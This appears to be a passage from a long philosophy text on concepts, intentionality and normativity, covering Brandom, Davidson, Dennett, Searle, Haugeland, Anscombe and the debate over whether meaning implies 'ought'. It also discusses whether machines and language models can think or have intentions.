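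At move 5 Ada agrees with Ben before withdrawing anything, so she is briefly committed to the cloth being both red and yellow. When she withdraws "red", she is no longer committed to the prediction about the wash, but she is still committed to "coloured" because "yellow" also commits her to it.

Ada also keeps a score, and it may differ from Ben's. After move 1, her score has no entry about the wash. No umpire keeps an official score, so they can only compare claims and argue.

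If Ben had at first believed Ada and told a colleague that the cloth was red, he could have referred the colleague to Ada for the reasons. His right to the claim would have depended on hers. This works only if someone can ultimately answer for the claim, which is why *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) holds that a machine's "assertions" justify a belief only when people accept responsibility for them.

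In *Dynamics, Brandom-Style*, Nickel reads the theory as a special version of dynamic semantics, which explains the meaning of a sentence by how it changes the state of a conversation. The table fits this reading because each line records how a sentence changed the score.

Ben challenges Ada only by telling her things, and *Making It Explicit* aims to show that a practice of only asserting and inferring could be a language. Millson's *How to Ask a Question in the Space of Reasons* (2014) argues instead that even a minimal language needs questions. Ben got a reason out of Ada by mentioning the lamp, so assertions can sometimes elicit reasons. But if he had known nothing about the lamp and had merely wondered how she could tell, he would have had no way to find out with only assertions. Millson's point adds to the account and keeps the scorekeeping.

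Laurier, in *How Normative Is Brandom's Inferentialism?*, raises a more serious problem. Brandom compares commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission, but Laurier argues that this comparison cannot be right. Someone who has an obligation to stay has no permission to leave, so obligation and permission can be defined in terms of each other. Commitment and entitlement are not related in this way. At move 5 Ada was committed to two claims and entitled to neither, and it would be odd to say that she had an obligation to believe both. Laurier doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. Perhaps "Ada is committed to the cloth's being coloured" means only that she said it was red and that red things are coloured. In that case the norms in Brandom's account come mainly from entitlement, the right to say something.

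### Sapience and sentience

Brandom calls conceptual understanding sapience and contrasts it with sentience, the feeling awareness that humans share with many other animals. A dog lying on the cloth is sentient because it can see the cloth and feel its warmth. But on Brandom's view it does not think that the cloth is warm, because it makes no claims that anyone could hold it to.

Brandom says that psychologists ask how creatures manage to think, while philosophers ask what counts as thinking. He is answering the philosophers' question, so he doesn't offer his view as a finding about dogs. An experiment could show that he is wrong about whether some animal meets his criterion for thinking, but it couldn't by itself show that he has chosen the wrong criterion. To a psychologist who uses "concept" for whatever lets bees sort patterns, he seems to have settled the matter by choosing a definition.

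In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, McDowell argues for drawing the line at language. He grants that an animal fleeing a predator acts sensibly, and sometimes inventively. The danger is a reason to flee, and the animal responds to it, but not as a reason, because it cannot step back and ask whether it should flee. McDowell thinks language makes this possible, since someone who can say how things are can consider a circumstance without immediately acting on it. Ada does this when Ben mentions the lamp. The cloth still looks red to her, but she asks whether that is a reason to call it red.

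The example makes it plausible that language helps people to step back, but it does not show that only language can. An animal that stops, looks again and changes course may be doing something similar, or it may only be responding to what it sees the second time.

Neither philosopher says that sapience requires sentience. Brandom says computers are not sentient because they are not alive, but he still considers artificial sapience a possibility worth investigating.

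### Whether concept use has simpler parts

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom treats the question of artificial intelligence as one about abilities. Some abilities break down into simpler ones. For example, a child who can multiply, subtract and follow instructions in order has all the abilities needed for long division. Brandom asks whether the ability to use concepts also breaks down into simpler abilities, ones that a creature or machine could have without using concepts. His version of functionalism about artificial intelligence is the view that it does. If this view is true, a programmer who could give a machine the simpler abilities would only have to find the right way to combine them.

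He thinks it is probably false, because of what happens when someone changes her mind. Suppose Ada learns that the lamp is red. She now has to reconsider every cloth she has sorted that evening and the colour of Ben's shirt, but not the date of the first performance, unless she believes that the electrician fits red bulbs only once a show has opened. Whether a new belief bears on an old one depends on what else she believes, so nobody could list in advance which beliefs to recheck. A program that rechecked everything after each change would never have time for anything else, and one that rechecked only the relevant beliefs would first have to find out which were relevant. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the frame problem.

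Brandom adds that language makes the problem far worse. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is running, so he turns every particle into a fridgeon by switching the refrigerator on. Speakers can define endlessly many such properties, and they have to ignore nearly all of them while noticing the few that matter. An animal without language can't pick these properties out, and so, Brandom argues, it has no ability to ignore them that we could build on.

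*A Defence of AI Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* replies that creatures without language also have to revise their beliefs in light of everything else they believe. A fox that finds the river frozen has to take into account that it can no longer drink there, and that both it and the dogs that hunt it can now cross. If foxes can do this, functionalists may include the ability among the simpler ones from which they hope to build concept use.

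This is a good reply to the claim that only language users face the problem. Speakers don't seem to consider fridgeons and then dismiss them, either. The thought never occurs to them, just as it never occurs to a fox. But the reply doesn't explain how the fox does this, so the frame problem remains a practical difficulty for engineers, even if it no longer separates speakers from those without language.

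Brandom accepts that something can start without concepts and later acquire them, since every child does. He thinks children learn to use concepts by training, which need not work by combining simpler abilities according to a recipe. His argument is therefore against one way of building a thinking machine, not against thinking machines as such. But training and recipes may be harder to separate than he supposes. Once training has fixed a neural network's weights, running it consists of simple arithmetic in a set order. If any such network used concepts, concept use could be broken down into simpler abilities, whether or not anyone could have written the recipe by hand.

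### How people come to be bound

Brandom still has to explain what makes Ada committed to anything. He looks to how people treat one another, because her past behaviour fits too many regularities to settle what she is committed to, and a written rule would need a further rule for applying it.

One of his examples is the old British custom of taking the queen's shilling. A man enlisted in the army by accepting a coin from a recruiting officer, so someone who took it in a tavern, thinking it was for drink, could learn the next morning that he was a soldier. He was a soldier because other people treated taking the coin as enlisting, not because of anything about the coin or his state of mind. Brandom thinks that asserting something is similar. When Ada says "This cloth is red", that allows others to hold her to the claim.

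Ada can choose whether to say that the cloth is red, but she can't choose what saying so commits her to. If she could, she could decide that her claim was compatible with the cloth being yellow, and nothing could show that she had made a mistake. Other people hold her to the consequences of her claims, and she holds them to the consequences of theirs. Brandom's account therefore requires the most social way of being answerable, in which speakers hold one another to a standard.

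But people can also be wrong to treat someone as bound. If the recruiting officer drags off a man who never touched the coin, the man is not a soldier, even if the officer treats him as one. Brandom accepts this, and says that a norm depends on when it is correct to treat someone as bound, not just on when people do. He is therefore explaining one norm by another. He leaves room for a later explanation of norms in terms that a biologist or social scientist could use, but does not supply one. So he adds nothing to what Sellars said about how creatures without any norms first acquired them.

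### Whether everyone can be wrong

Suppose that Ben never recognises the torn corner, nobody takes the cloth outside, and the whole theatre agrees that it is red. If norms come from how people treat one another, what could make everyone in the theatre wrong?

Brandom says that we assess an assertion by whether the speaker was entitled to make it and by whether it is true. Some philosophers have tried to reduce truth to entitlement by saying that a claim is true if people would be entitled to it under ideal conditions. Brandom considers this hopeless because any useful description of ideal conditions already relies on the idea of truth. He instead tries to use commitments and entitlements to explain how claims can have content that has nothing to do with anybody's attitudes.

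Brandom can do this using incompatibility. "The cloth is red" and "Everyone here accepts that the cloth is red" are incompatible with different claims. "The cloth is yellow" is incompatible only with the first, and "Nobody has any opinion about the cloth" only with the second. The people in the theatre respect these differences themselves, so by their own standards the two claims differ in content. The first is about the cloth, and it can be false even if everyone accepts it.

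This deals with mistakes about cloth, but it does less for mistakes about the standards, such as a whole community's being wrong about what follows from a claim. An example of Brandom's helps with the second kind. Suppose people hold that any liquid that tastes sour is an acid, and that acids turn litmus paper red. Then they find a liquid that tastes sour and turns litmus paper blue. They are now committed to incompatible claims about the colour of the paper, and they have to change either their observations or their concept of an acid. The townspeople whose sums did not match their sheep were in the same position.

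Even if nobody ever dips the paper in, Brandom can say that their concept was faulty all along, since the paper would have turned blue. That seems right, but then the concept is faulty because of how the liquid would affect the paper, not because of how people treat one another.

### Whether thought answers to the world

McDowell and Brandom agree about a good deal. In *On the Way to a Pragmatist Theory of the Categories*, Brandom (2026) counts them both among the philosophers Richard Rorty called left-wing Sellarsians, who take their lead from Sellars's remark about the space of reasons. Millikan belongs to the right wing, which gives more weight to Sellars's respect for science.

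McDowell objects that thought has to answer to the world and not only to other speakers. He had argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that if experience caused our beliefs but gave us no reasons for them, our thinking would have no contact with anything outside it. Brandom's account of observation seems open to this objection. When Ada looks at the cloth in daylight, the cloth causes her to say "yellow". Her report is justified if the person keeping score is right to think her reliable about colours, so the justification seems to come from the scorekeeper rather than the cloth.

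Brandom's reply starts from the difference between what a speaker acknowledges and what follows from her claim. After move 1, Ben counted Ada as committed to the claim that the cloth would run in the wash, though she knew nothing about the dye. Listeners routinely go beyond what a speaker acknowledges when they report what she said. Eppler and Heil, in *Towards a Pragmatical Grounding of Large Language Models*, give the example of a speaker who says that Kamala Harris is vice president but does not know that she used to be attorney general of California. A listener who does know can report that the speaker said of a former attorney general that she was vice president. Similarly, Ben can say afterwards that Ada called a yellow cloth red. She would never have put it that way, but his listeners can learn from the report which thing she was talking about and where she went wrong.

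So Ben judges Ada's claim by the cloth itself, not by her opinion of it or anyone else's. He has to rely on his own beliefs about the cloth, and he may be mistaken. But someone else can distinguish what Ben takes to be correct from what is correct, and Ben can do the same with what he thought yesterday. On Brandom's account, nobody's judgment settles what is correct, not even the whole community's. Speakers disagree about what is correct, but they all draw this distinction.

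The reply answers the charge that Brandom has replaced truth with agreement, but it does not fully answer McDowell. He can grant that everyone distinguishes between the cloth and opinions about it and still ask how the cloth gives anyone a reason. Suppose Ada takes the cloth into the yard alone and sees that it is yellow. If someone later asks how she knows, she will say that she saw it, without mentioning what other people think of her eyesight. Brandom can correctly point out that she was just as confident under the red lamp, and that Ben had to tell her she couldn't judge the color by looking there. This explains why people need each other's criticism. But Ben was right about the lamp because it was red, and it would have misled Ada just as badly if he had never noticed it.

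## Error, intention and derived meaning: Davidson, Dennett and Haugeland

Ben could correct Ada because both distinguished between how the cloth looked and what colour it was. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature that cannot distinguish how things seem from how they are has no beliefs at all, and that only creatures that talk to one another can make this distinction. Daniel Dennett required far less for belief, and was willing to say that a dog or even a chess computer has beliefs.

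### The dog at the wrong tree

Davidson's example of the dog comes from a story by Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple nearby. The dog misses this, puts its paws on the trunk of the oak and barks into the branches. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Malcolm, as Griffin notes in *Brandom and the brutes* (2018), ended up with the odd view that animals can think but have no thoughts.

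One of Davidson's objections was that the dog knows too little about trees. His main argument, which he gave in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and again in *Rational Animals* (1982), would apply even to a dog that knew a great deal about them:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief, which includes understanding that a belief can be false.
2. Only a creature that communicates in language can have that concept.
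3. The dog has no language, so it has no beliefs.

In support of step 1, Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, describes someone who believes there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and is surprised to find none. Davidson says that to be surprised is to recognise a difference between what one thought and what is the case. An earthworm that eats poison recognises no such difference. It has not mistaken the poison for food, because the poison simply caused it to eat.

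Suppose the cat now mews from the maple and the dog runs over to it. If the dog is only responding to one stimulus after another, as the earthworm would, we can say that it was at the wrong tree, but it has made no mistake from its own point of view.

The earthworm example shows that some mistakes exist only for an onlooker. Davidson needs the stronger claim that a creature unable to think about its beliefs doesn't have any. He argues that applying a concept means classifying something, that one can always classify wrongly, and that whoever applies a concept must therefore have the idea of truth. But the fact that a belief can be false doesn't imply that the believer knows it can be.

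The requirement looks too strong when applied to small children. In a test that van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) describe in *Large Language Models*, a child sees that a Smarties box contains something else, such as a pencil, and has to say what a friend who hasn't looked inside would think is in it. Most three-year-olds say a pencil. Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington (1988) also asked children what they themselves had thought before the box was opened, and many three-year-olds again gave the true contents. Yet a minute earlier they had said that the box contained sweets, and it is hard to describe this without saying that they believed it.

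Davidson could answer that these children partly have the concept of belief. He accepts that thought comes in degrees, and sees little point in deciding exactly where it begins. But then the dog could partly have the concept too.

Davidson's reason for step 2 is that we need the concept of belief to make sense of what people say. Suppose a visitor looks at a heron and says, "There's a stork." She may use "stork" to mean heron, or she may have mistaken this bird for a stork. To interpret her, her listeners have to choose between an unusual meaning and a false belief. The example shows that interpreters need the concept of belief, but not that interpreting speech is the only way to acquire it. A hunter who lays a false trail also has a use for the idea that someone else is mistaken.

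### Two creatures and a cow

Davidson tried to fill this gap with triangulation, which first appeared as an analogy in *Rational Animals*, according to Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011). A surveyor who sights a tower from both ends of a line of known length can calculate where the tower is, but someone who can't move from one spot knows only its direction. Davidson thought a creature on its own is like the person who can't move.

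Davidson develops the idea in *Externalisms*, starting by asking what a creature is responding to. When a creature makes a noise at a cow, the cow is one cause of the noise, but so are the light reaching the creature's eyes, the activity in its retinas and, far enough back, the big bang. Suppose a second creature responds at the same times. Each has its own retinal activity, but the causal chains leading to their responses meet at the cow.

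The second creature also allows for error. One of them may make its cow noise at a fake cow when the other does not, and Davidson insists that the creatures themselves must be able to notice this difference. Each must therefore connect the other's responses with the things they both perceive, like two lionesses who corner a gazelle while watching both it and each other.

Davidson regards this triangle as necessary for thought but not sufficient. An African bird that likes honey but can't open a hive leads people to one, and corrects their course if they stray. He sees no reason to think the bird has any idea of failing to do what it intended. He also doesn't think that agreement makes a response correct, since all the sunflowers in a field turn to the sun together without following a rule. He says that language must be added, but admits that this answer is unhelpful, because whoever has language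 already has thought. He writes that "it is probably beyond our powers to tell" how a learner comes to grasp the idea of error.

The analogy suggests an objection, because a surveyor can work alone by walking from one end of the line to the other. Similarly, one animal can look at a thing from two sides, or look and then sniff. The patterns on its retinas change as it moves, while the cow stays the same. If it responds one way to what it sees and another to what it smells, its responses conflict, just as the two creatures' responses did. Davidson could reply that this clash doesn't give the animal the idea that one response is wrong, but he says the same about a clash between two creatures. If something further turns the clash between two creatures into a recognised error, he gives no convincing reason why it couldn't do the same for one.

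His own sign of the difference between being right and following the crowd is a readiness to change one's mind because the new view fits further observations better, not because others disagree. A solitary animal might show this readiness. If the dog circled the oak, found no scent and went to check the maple before hearing anything from it, that would be better evidence of belief than running towards a mew.

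### Belief as whatever makes prediction work

Both Davidson and Dennett explain belief by asking how an interpreter would make sense of a creature, but Davidson thinks that the creature must also be able to interpret others. Dennett drops this condition. In his method, the intentional stance, we assume that something is rational, work out what it ought to believe, given what it has encountered, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do what would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

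This works well for the dog, which wants the cat and last saw it heading for the oak. We can predict that the dog will stay at the oak until it gets some sign that the cat is elsewhere. For Dennett, the success of such predictions is enough to make it true that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. There doesn't have to be a fact about whether the dog thinks of the oak as an oak, a tree or something cats climb.

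One objection to Dennett's test is that it gives everything beliefs. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes this is the best place to be. Dennett answers that we already expect a heavy object to stay where it is, so attributing the belief adds nothing to our prediction. But attributing beliefs and desires to a chess computer lets a player who knows nothing about its program predict that it will recapture a queen.

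Another objection is that Dennett's view seems to make belief depend on how we choose to look at something. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* reports that critics have attacked this idea, "often intemperately". Dennett replies in *Real Patterns* (1991) that we choose whether to look for the pattern in a creature's behaviour, but the pattern is there either way.

Van Dijk and colleagues take a similar approach to language models. They ask when people can reasonably attribute understanding to a model, rather than whether it "really" understands. Their reason is that such attributions give people a simpler way to describe complex machinery and help them predict its behaviour. The question is sensible for someone who has to work with a model, but answering it doesn't distinguish following a rule from conforming to it, since either would make the model predictable.

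### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett's best-known example of error is a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When someone puts in a quarter, the machine goes into a physical state Dennett calls Q and accepts the coin. Sometimes a worthless metal slug puts it into Q, and we say the machine has made a mistake. As Kripke said of calculators, this counts as a mistake only because of what the machine is for.

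Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. For some years the American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and vending machines can't tell the two apart. A quarter-balboa puts the machine into Q. In the United States this would have been an error, but once the machine is in use in Panama it is correct, and accepting a US quarter is the error, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

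Dennett says that whether the machine is right to accept its first quarter-balboa depends on how it got to Panama. If the owner of the local franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, its first response was correct. If it arrived by accident, its first response meant nothing, though its later ones would count as correct as soon as somebody saw that it was useful and put it to work.

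Few people would object to this account of a vending machine, but Dennett also applies it to human beings. He imagines a man, Jones, who unknowingly travels to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. When Jones sees one, does he falsely believe he is seeing a horse, or truly believe he is seeing a schmorse? Many philosophers think there must be an answer, even if nobody can find it. Dennett thinks there need be no deeper fact than the ones that settle what the machine's state means.

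If a biologist explained to Jones how schmorses differ from horses, he could take back what he had said or decide to call both animals horses. The coin machine can do neither, so what counts as its error depends entirely on its users. Dennett can accept this contrast but would treat it as a difference in sophistication.

### Calculators and the Chinese Room

Dennett's opponents say that the coin machine's state is about quarters only because people use it to detect them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, which a thing has when it is about something only because others use or interpret it that way. A thing with original intentionality is about something in its own right. A calculator displaying 7735 reads "SELL" when held upside down. Whether the display is a number or a word depends on the people who made and use the calculator, not on the lit segments. In *Darwin's "strange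 inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett credits Alan Turing with the insight that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is.

John Searle argued in 1980 that no computer can understand anything merely by running a program. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either, since it would have nothing that he lacks.

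The usual reply is that Searle is only part of the room, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender of the reply can say that the memorised program might support an understanding of Chinese that the English-speaking Searle can't report on. This sounds strange, but that doesn't refute it. The example does show that someone can carry out every step of a program without understanding what the symbols mean.

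Davidson also thinks that good answers are not enough, but for a different reason. Turing had proposed testing a machine by typed conversation. Davidson objects that the interrogator can't tell whether the machine's words are connected with anything, because its programmer may have supplied all the connections. The interrogator needs to see the machine and check whether its words depend on things that both of them can observe. Davidson also requires the machine to have the right history, because a machine that has never encountered a dog, and has no memory of one, can't mean dog by "dog".

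Davidson saw no reason in principle why a machine with such a body and history couldn't think. Searle disagreed, because pictures from a camera would reach the man in the room as more symbols that he didn't understand. But the same reasoning would imply that Searle didn't understand English, which he did, since a nerve cell in his head also receives signals without knowing what they are about. So the man's failure to understand the symbols doesn't settle whether the robot understands.

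Dennett tried to show that our intentionality is derived too. Suppose you want to see the year 2401 and arrange to spend the centuries asleep in a capsule. To keep the capsule safe, you build a robot that carries it around, finds energy and makes plans in circumstances you couldn't foresee. All the robot's goals ultimately come from yours. But according to Richard Dawkins, human beings are survival machines for their genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's meanings are derived, so are ours, though they derive from natural selection rather than a designer.

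Davidson also considered a survival robot and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that it could make mistakes only from the point of view of those who designed it for a purpose. Both descriptions leave out whether the robot ever checks one reading against another and drops the one that doesn't fit. Davidson's verdict seems right for a robot that never does this, but one that does can make mistakes from its own point of view, at least in a rudimentary way, wherever its goals came from.

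### Refusing to put up with an impossible bishop

John Haugeland thought that genuine intentionality requires more than predictability or a useful purpose. In *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998), he uses chess to explain what else is needed. Suppose a player sees that her opponent's bishop, which started on a white square, is now on a black one. Bishops move diagonally, so this can't happen in a proper game. She looks again, goes back over the moves and asks whether someone knocked the board, rather than just concluding that bishops sometimes switch to squares of the other colour. If nothing explains it and it keeps happening, she has to stop, because they are no longer playing chess.

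The player can discover a mistake only if she can see positions that the rules exclude and refuses to accept them. Haugeland calls this refusal a commitment. Brandom uses the word for something that other people can attribute to a speaker who never thought of it, whereas Haugeland's player makes the commitment herself, and nobody else has to keep track of it.

He thought science works in a similar way. If a measurement conflicts with a law of physics, the physicist first suspects the instrument. But if every check gives the same result, she must be ready to give up the law, even if her life's work depends on it.

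A chess program also rejects illegal moves, but if a programmer changed one line so that bishops moved like rooks, it would enforce the new rule just as strictly. Haugeland had written in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) builds on this view to distinguish reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the calculation and pattern-finding at which computers, including those that learn from data, excel. Judgment requires a system to care about the difference between its representations and the world, and to hold the representations answerable to the world.

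For example, a program may find tumours in X-rays more reliably than a radiologist. But when the heart appears on the wrong side, the radiologist wonders whether someone reversed the image or the patient has a rare condition. She treats the image as evidence about a person. Engineers could add a check for reversed images, but Smith would say that the program still doesn't care whether there is a patient.

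It isn't clear how much caring a judgment needs. A bored clerk can judge that 68 plus 57 is 125 without caring whether the company's figures are right. Haugeland could reply that even this clerk won't accept both 125 and 115 as the answer. That seems true, but then the commitment Haugeland requires amounts to noticing conflicts and doing something about them, which an animal or a machine might also do. If Haugeland and Smith mean that a thinker must have something at stake, they need a separate argument that nothing can be correct or incorrect by its own standards unless it has something at stake.

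### What intention adds

An intention sets its own standard, which the action has to fit. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he has bought margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't put it right by crossing out "butter". If the detective writes down butter when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, which, like a belief, has to fit what happens.

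Anscombe ties intentional action to the question "Why are you doing that?", when used to request a reason. A person can reject the question by answering "I didn't know I was." If they accept it, they can often give a series of answers, each stating the aim of the step before. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside.

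She didn't think that only speakers have intentions. A cat crouches and creeps forward to catch a bird, although nobody can ask it why. On her view, the dog can likewise paw the trunk in order to reach the cat. Davidson can't accept this, because he denies that the dog has beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that, for him, an action done for a reason requires a belief paired with a desire or similar attitude. He also argues that a chess computer could want to win only if it had a general idea of winning and other desires that could compete with this one.

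Michael Bratman's planning theory, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), is mainly about how intentions fit together. A woman can want both to go to the cinema tonight and to stay at home without making a mistake, but she makes one if she intends to do both. She also makes a mistake if she intends to catch a train and believes she must leave now to catch it but does not intend to leave, even if every belief behind her plan is true.

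A thermostat fails both tests. It turns on the furnace to warm the room only in the sense that somebody installed it for that purpose, and it has no plans that could conflict. A language model with access to the web is harder to dismiss. Suppose a user asks it to arrange a day out. It plans a museum visit, finds that the museum is closed on Mondays, chooses a gallery instead and drops the bus ticket, which was needed only for the museum. When asked why it looked up the opening hours, it answers that it wanted to be sure the museum would be open.

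The answer has the form Anscombe's question requires, but the model may have produced it only because people usually give such answers. A better test is to change the goal and see whether the steps change with it. If the user says she has already seen the museum and only wants lunch nearby, a model that was checking the museum's opening hours to help with her visit should switch to checking those of nearby cafés.

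A similar test could check whether Bratman's norms guide the model. Someone could delete the gallery booking from the model's plan but leave the visit in. If the model carried on and never booked, its earlier plan would have conformed to the norm that a plan must include the means to its ends, but the norm would not have guided what the model did. If the model restored the booking or gave up the visit in response to the gap, it would be correcting a fault in its own plan. That would be enough for Dennett to say that the model intended the visit, though Davidson would still ask whether it had ever had any contact with galleries.

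## The argument that concepts are not normative

It seems natural to say that the woman who intends to catch a train ought to intend to leave for it, and just as natural to say that someone who calls a green tie red has done what she ought not to do. Kripke, Sellars and Brandom rely on some form of the second thought. Their critics answer that people can apply a word or a concept incorrectly without failing to do anything they ought to do. If the critics are right, the first premise of the argument that descends from Kant, that applying a concept can be right or wrong, is true but contains no norm.

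### From "correct" to "ought"

Kripke held that someone who means addition by "plus" ought to say that 68 + 57 is 125, whatever she will in fact say. In his words, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, extended the point to every word that means something. Applied to Ann, who sells ties, the reasoning goes like this:

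1. Ann means green by "green".
2. So it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if, and only if, the thing is green.
3. So she ought to apply "green" to a thing if, and only if, the thing is green.

Glüer and Wikforss named this the simple argument. To apply "green" is to say of something that it is green, so Ann isn't applying the word when she asks whether any green ties are left.

The argument would be so useful to Kripke because it relies on no theory of what meaning is. If anyone who understands the word "meaning" can see that what a word means implies something about what speakers ought to say, then a theory that explains meaning by speakers' dispositions fails at once, because Ann's dispositions settle only what she will say, not what she ought to say.

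Step 3 would require Ann to call every leaf and every lettuce in the world green, and it is hard to see how she could have an obligation that she can't meet. Suppose we say instead that she ought to call a thing green only if it is green. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi object that this rule forbids nothing. If the tie is red, Ann has no obligation to call it green, but she might still be free to do so. Daniel Whiting solves the problem by replacing "ought" with "may", so that Ann may call a thing green if, and only if, it is green. She can then ignore the lettuces, but she may not call a red tie green. This fits his general thesis in *Is meaning fraught with ought?* (2009), which is about how a speaker should or may use an expression.

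The more serious problem is getting from step 2 to any claim of this kind. Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss all accept step 2, but they think "correct" may do no more there than sort Ann's statements into true and false ones. We can sort people into those over two metres tall and everyone else without implying that anyone ought to be over two metres tall. A basketball coach who wants very tall players ought to choose from the people over two metres, but this ought depends on what she wants. Similarly, Ann ought to call only green things green if she wants to speak truly. Any fact can produce an ought in this way, even one that is not normative. If it is raining and Ann wants to stay dry, she ought to take an umbrella.

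Defenders of the argument reply that "correct" means more than "true". Gideon Rosen's example is a pianist who plays the notes of the Moonlight Sonata. When we call her performance correct, we say that she played those notes and also that playing them is what makes a performance of that piece correct. Glüer and Wikforss can accept this and still ask why a theory of meaning needs this richer notion of correctness, since Ann's statements fall into the same two groups under either notion. This shows that step 2 alone can't establish that meaning implies oughts, though it doesn't prove that meaning implies none.

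### A lie about a tie

Ann wants to keep the last green tie for her brother. When a customer phones to ask what colour it is, she says "It's red". She has applied "red" to a green thing, so her statement is incorrect in the sense of step 2, but she has not misused the word. Her lie will deceive the customer only because they both use "red" to mean red. She may have broken a moral rule, or a rule about assertion such as Timothy Williamson's rule that people must assert only what they know, but neither is a rule about the meaning of "red".

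Whiting answers that other considerations can outweigh the obligations that come from meaning. A man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may rightly miss it to help at an accident, but the promise still gave him some obligation to go. Hattiangadi replies that a mere lack of interest cannot override an obligation, even one that other obligations can outweigh. Suppose a man at a dull party tells another guest that his car is green when it is blue, and neither of them cares whether it is true. Hattiangadi thinks he had no obligation to say "blue", while Whiting thinks he did but that his offence was trivial.

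The party case does not settle the matter, because some genuine obligations lapse when nobody wants them kept, as the promise would if the friend no longer felt like lunch. So even if the man has no obligation at the party, speakers might have one in other situations. But Whiting needs a reason to think that they do, and the only thing wrong with the man's remark seems to be that it was false.

Buleandra (2008), in *Normativity and correctness*, criticises Hattiangadi for not distinguishing between using a term correctly and applying it truthfully. On this view, Ann used "red" correctly when she lied. But a speaker who thinks "arcane" means ancient and praises the arcane church in his village breaks a rule of meaning. He has chosen the wrong word, even if the church is ancient.

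He ought to choose another word if he wants people to understand him, but this ought, too, depends on what someone wants. The reply is also hard to extend from words to concepts. The man has attached the wrong word to the concept ancient, but his thinking involves no further label that he could get wrong. If he infers that the church has stood for centuries and that its roof probably needs attention, he is using the concept ancient, and using it well.

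### Belief as a fallback

Boghossian came to agree with much of this criticism. In *Is Meaning Normative?* (2005), he describes his earlier use of the phrase "the normativity of meaning" as "misleading at best". He thinks the meaning of a word implies only oughts that depend on the speaker's desires. But he argues that belief is different. Whatever Ann wants, she ought to believe that the tie is green, even while she tells the customer it is red. A person who deliberately says something false is still making an assertion, whereas a mental state that was not supposed to be true would not be a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* traces the slogan that belief aims at truth to Bernard Williams in 1973.

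The norm Boghossian has in mind is that people ought to believe only what is true. Nobody can follow it directly, because false beliefs look the same as true ones to the person who has them. He compares it with the stock trader's rule "Buy low, sell high". A trader can't see that today's price is low compared with next month's, so she goes by charts or company accounts. Believers likewise go by evidence, and the norm of truth explains why they should.

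In *Against Content Normativity*, Glüer and Wikforss (2009) reject the attempt to derive norms for content from norms for belief. One of their objections is that the norm of truth can't guide anyone. To apply it to the tie, Ann must first decide whether the tie is green. By then she already has a belief, and following the norm will mean keeping it, whichever belief it is.

This is a good objection if we consider only the moment when Ann forms the belief. Over a longer period, the norm seems to have some role. If she takes the tie outside and sees that it is blue, the norm requires her to give up what she believed in the shop. Glüer and Wikforss could answer that she would give it up anyway, because she can see that the tie is blue and knows that blue things aren't green.

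Fred Dretske and others deny that the norm belongs to belief. They hold that beliefs are by nature true or false, and that true ones are usually more useful. If Ann has a false belief about which tie is green, she will wrap the wrong one for her brother. But a false belief about how many buttons Kant's coat had may make no difference to anybody. On Dretske's view, nothing need be wrong with this belief except that it is false.

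Boghossian, in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, holds that calling a belief incorrect already implies that it is defective. A belief can be defective in this way even if, given misleading evidence, the person ought to have held it. "Correct" is then used to evaluate a belief without prescribing what anyone should do. In Sellars's terms, a false belief violates an ought-to-be, as a clock that runs late does.

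Even if there are norms for belief, they may have nothing to do with concepts as such. Ann uses the concept green when she hopes that the tie is green, and also when she idly imagines a green tie. Boghossian says that when people merely entertain thoughts, "you can do what you want with them". In 2005 he left open whether we can understand what it is for a thought to have content without first understanding belief. We may not be able to understand desire without understanding belief, since nobody can want it to snow while believing that it is already snowing. In the later essay he attributes the norms to belief and sees no reason to attribute them to content.

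Even if concepts are not themselves normative, a follower of Kant can still connect them to norms. Kant thought that concepts are for judging, so a creature that could entertain thoughts but never judge anything would not have concepts. If he was right, and if judgments are subject to a norm, then everyone who has concepts is subject to a norm, though it is a norm for judging.

### Wedgwood and Gibbard

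Ralph Wedgwood also thinks that belief is essentially normative, but he goes further and uses norms to explain how thoughts come to have content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that only a thinker's rational dispositions determine what her thoughts are about. This would help explain how the woman who forgets to carry when she is tired can be mistaken when she says that 68 + 57 is 115. Her disposition to give that answer is not rational, so it does not affect what she means by "plus".

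But Kripke's problem about error returns, because saying 115 would be perfectly rational if she meant adding without carrying. This does not make Wedgwood's view contradictory, because he does not claim to explain meaning without normative notions. It does make the view hard to use as a test of what a person, an animal or a machine is thinking.

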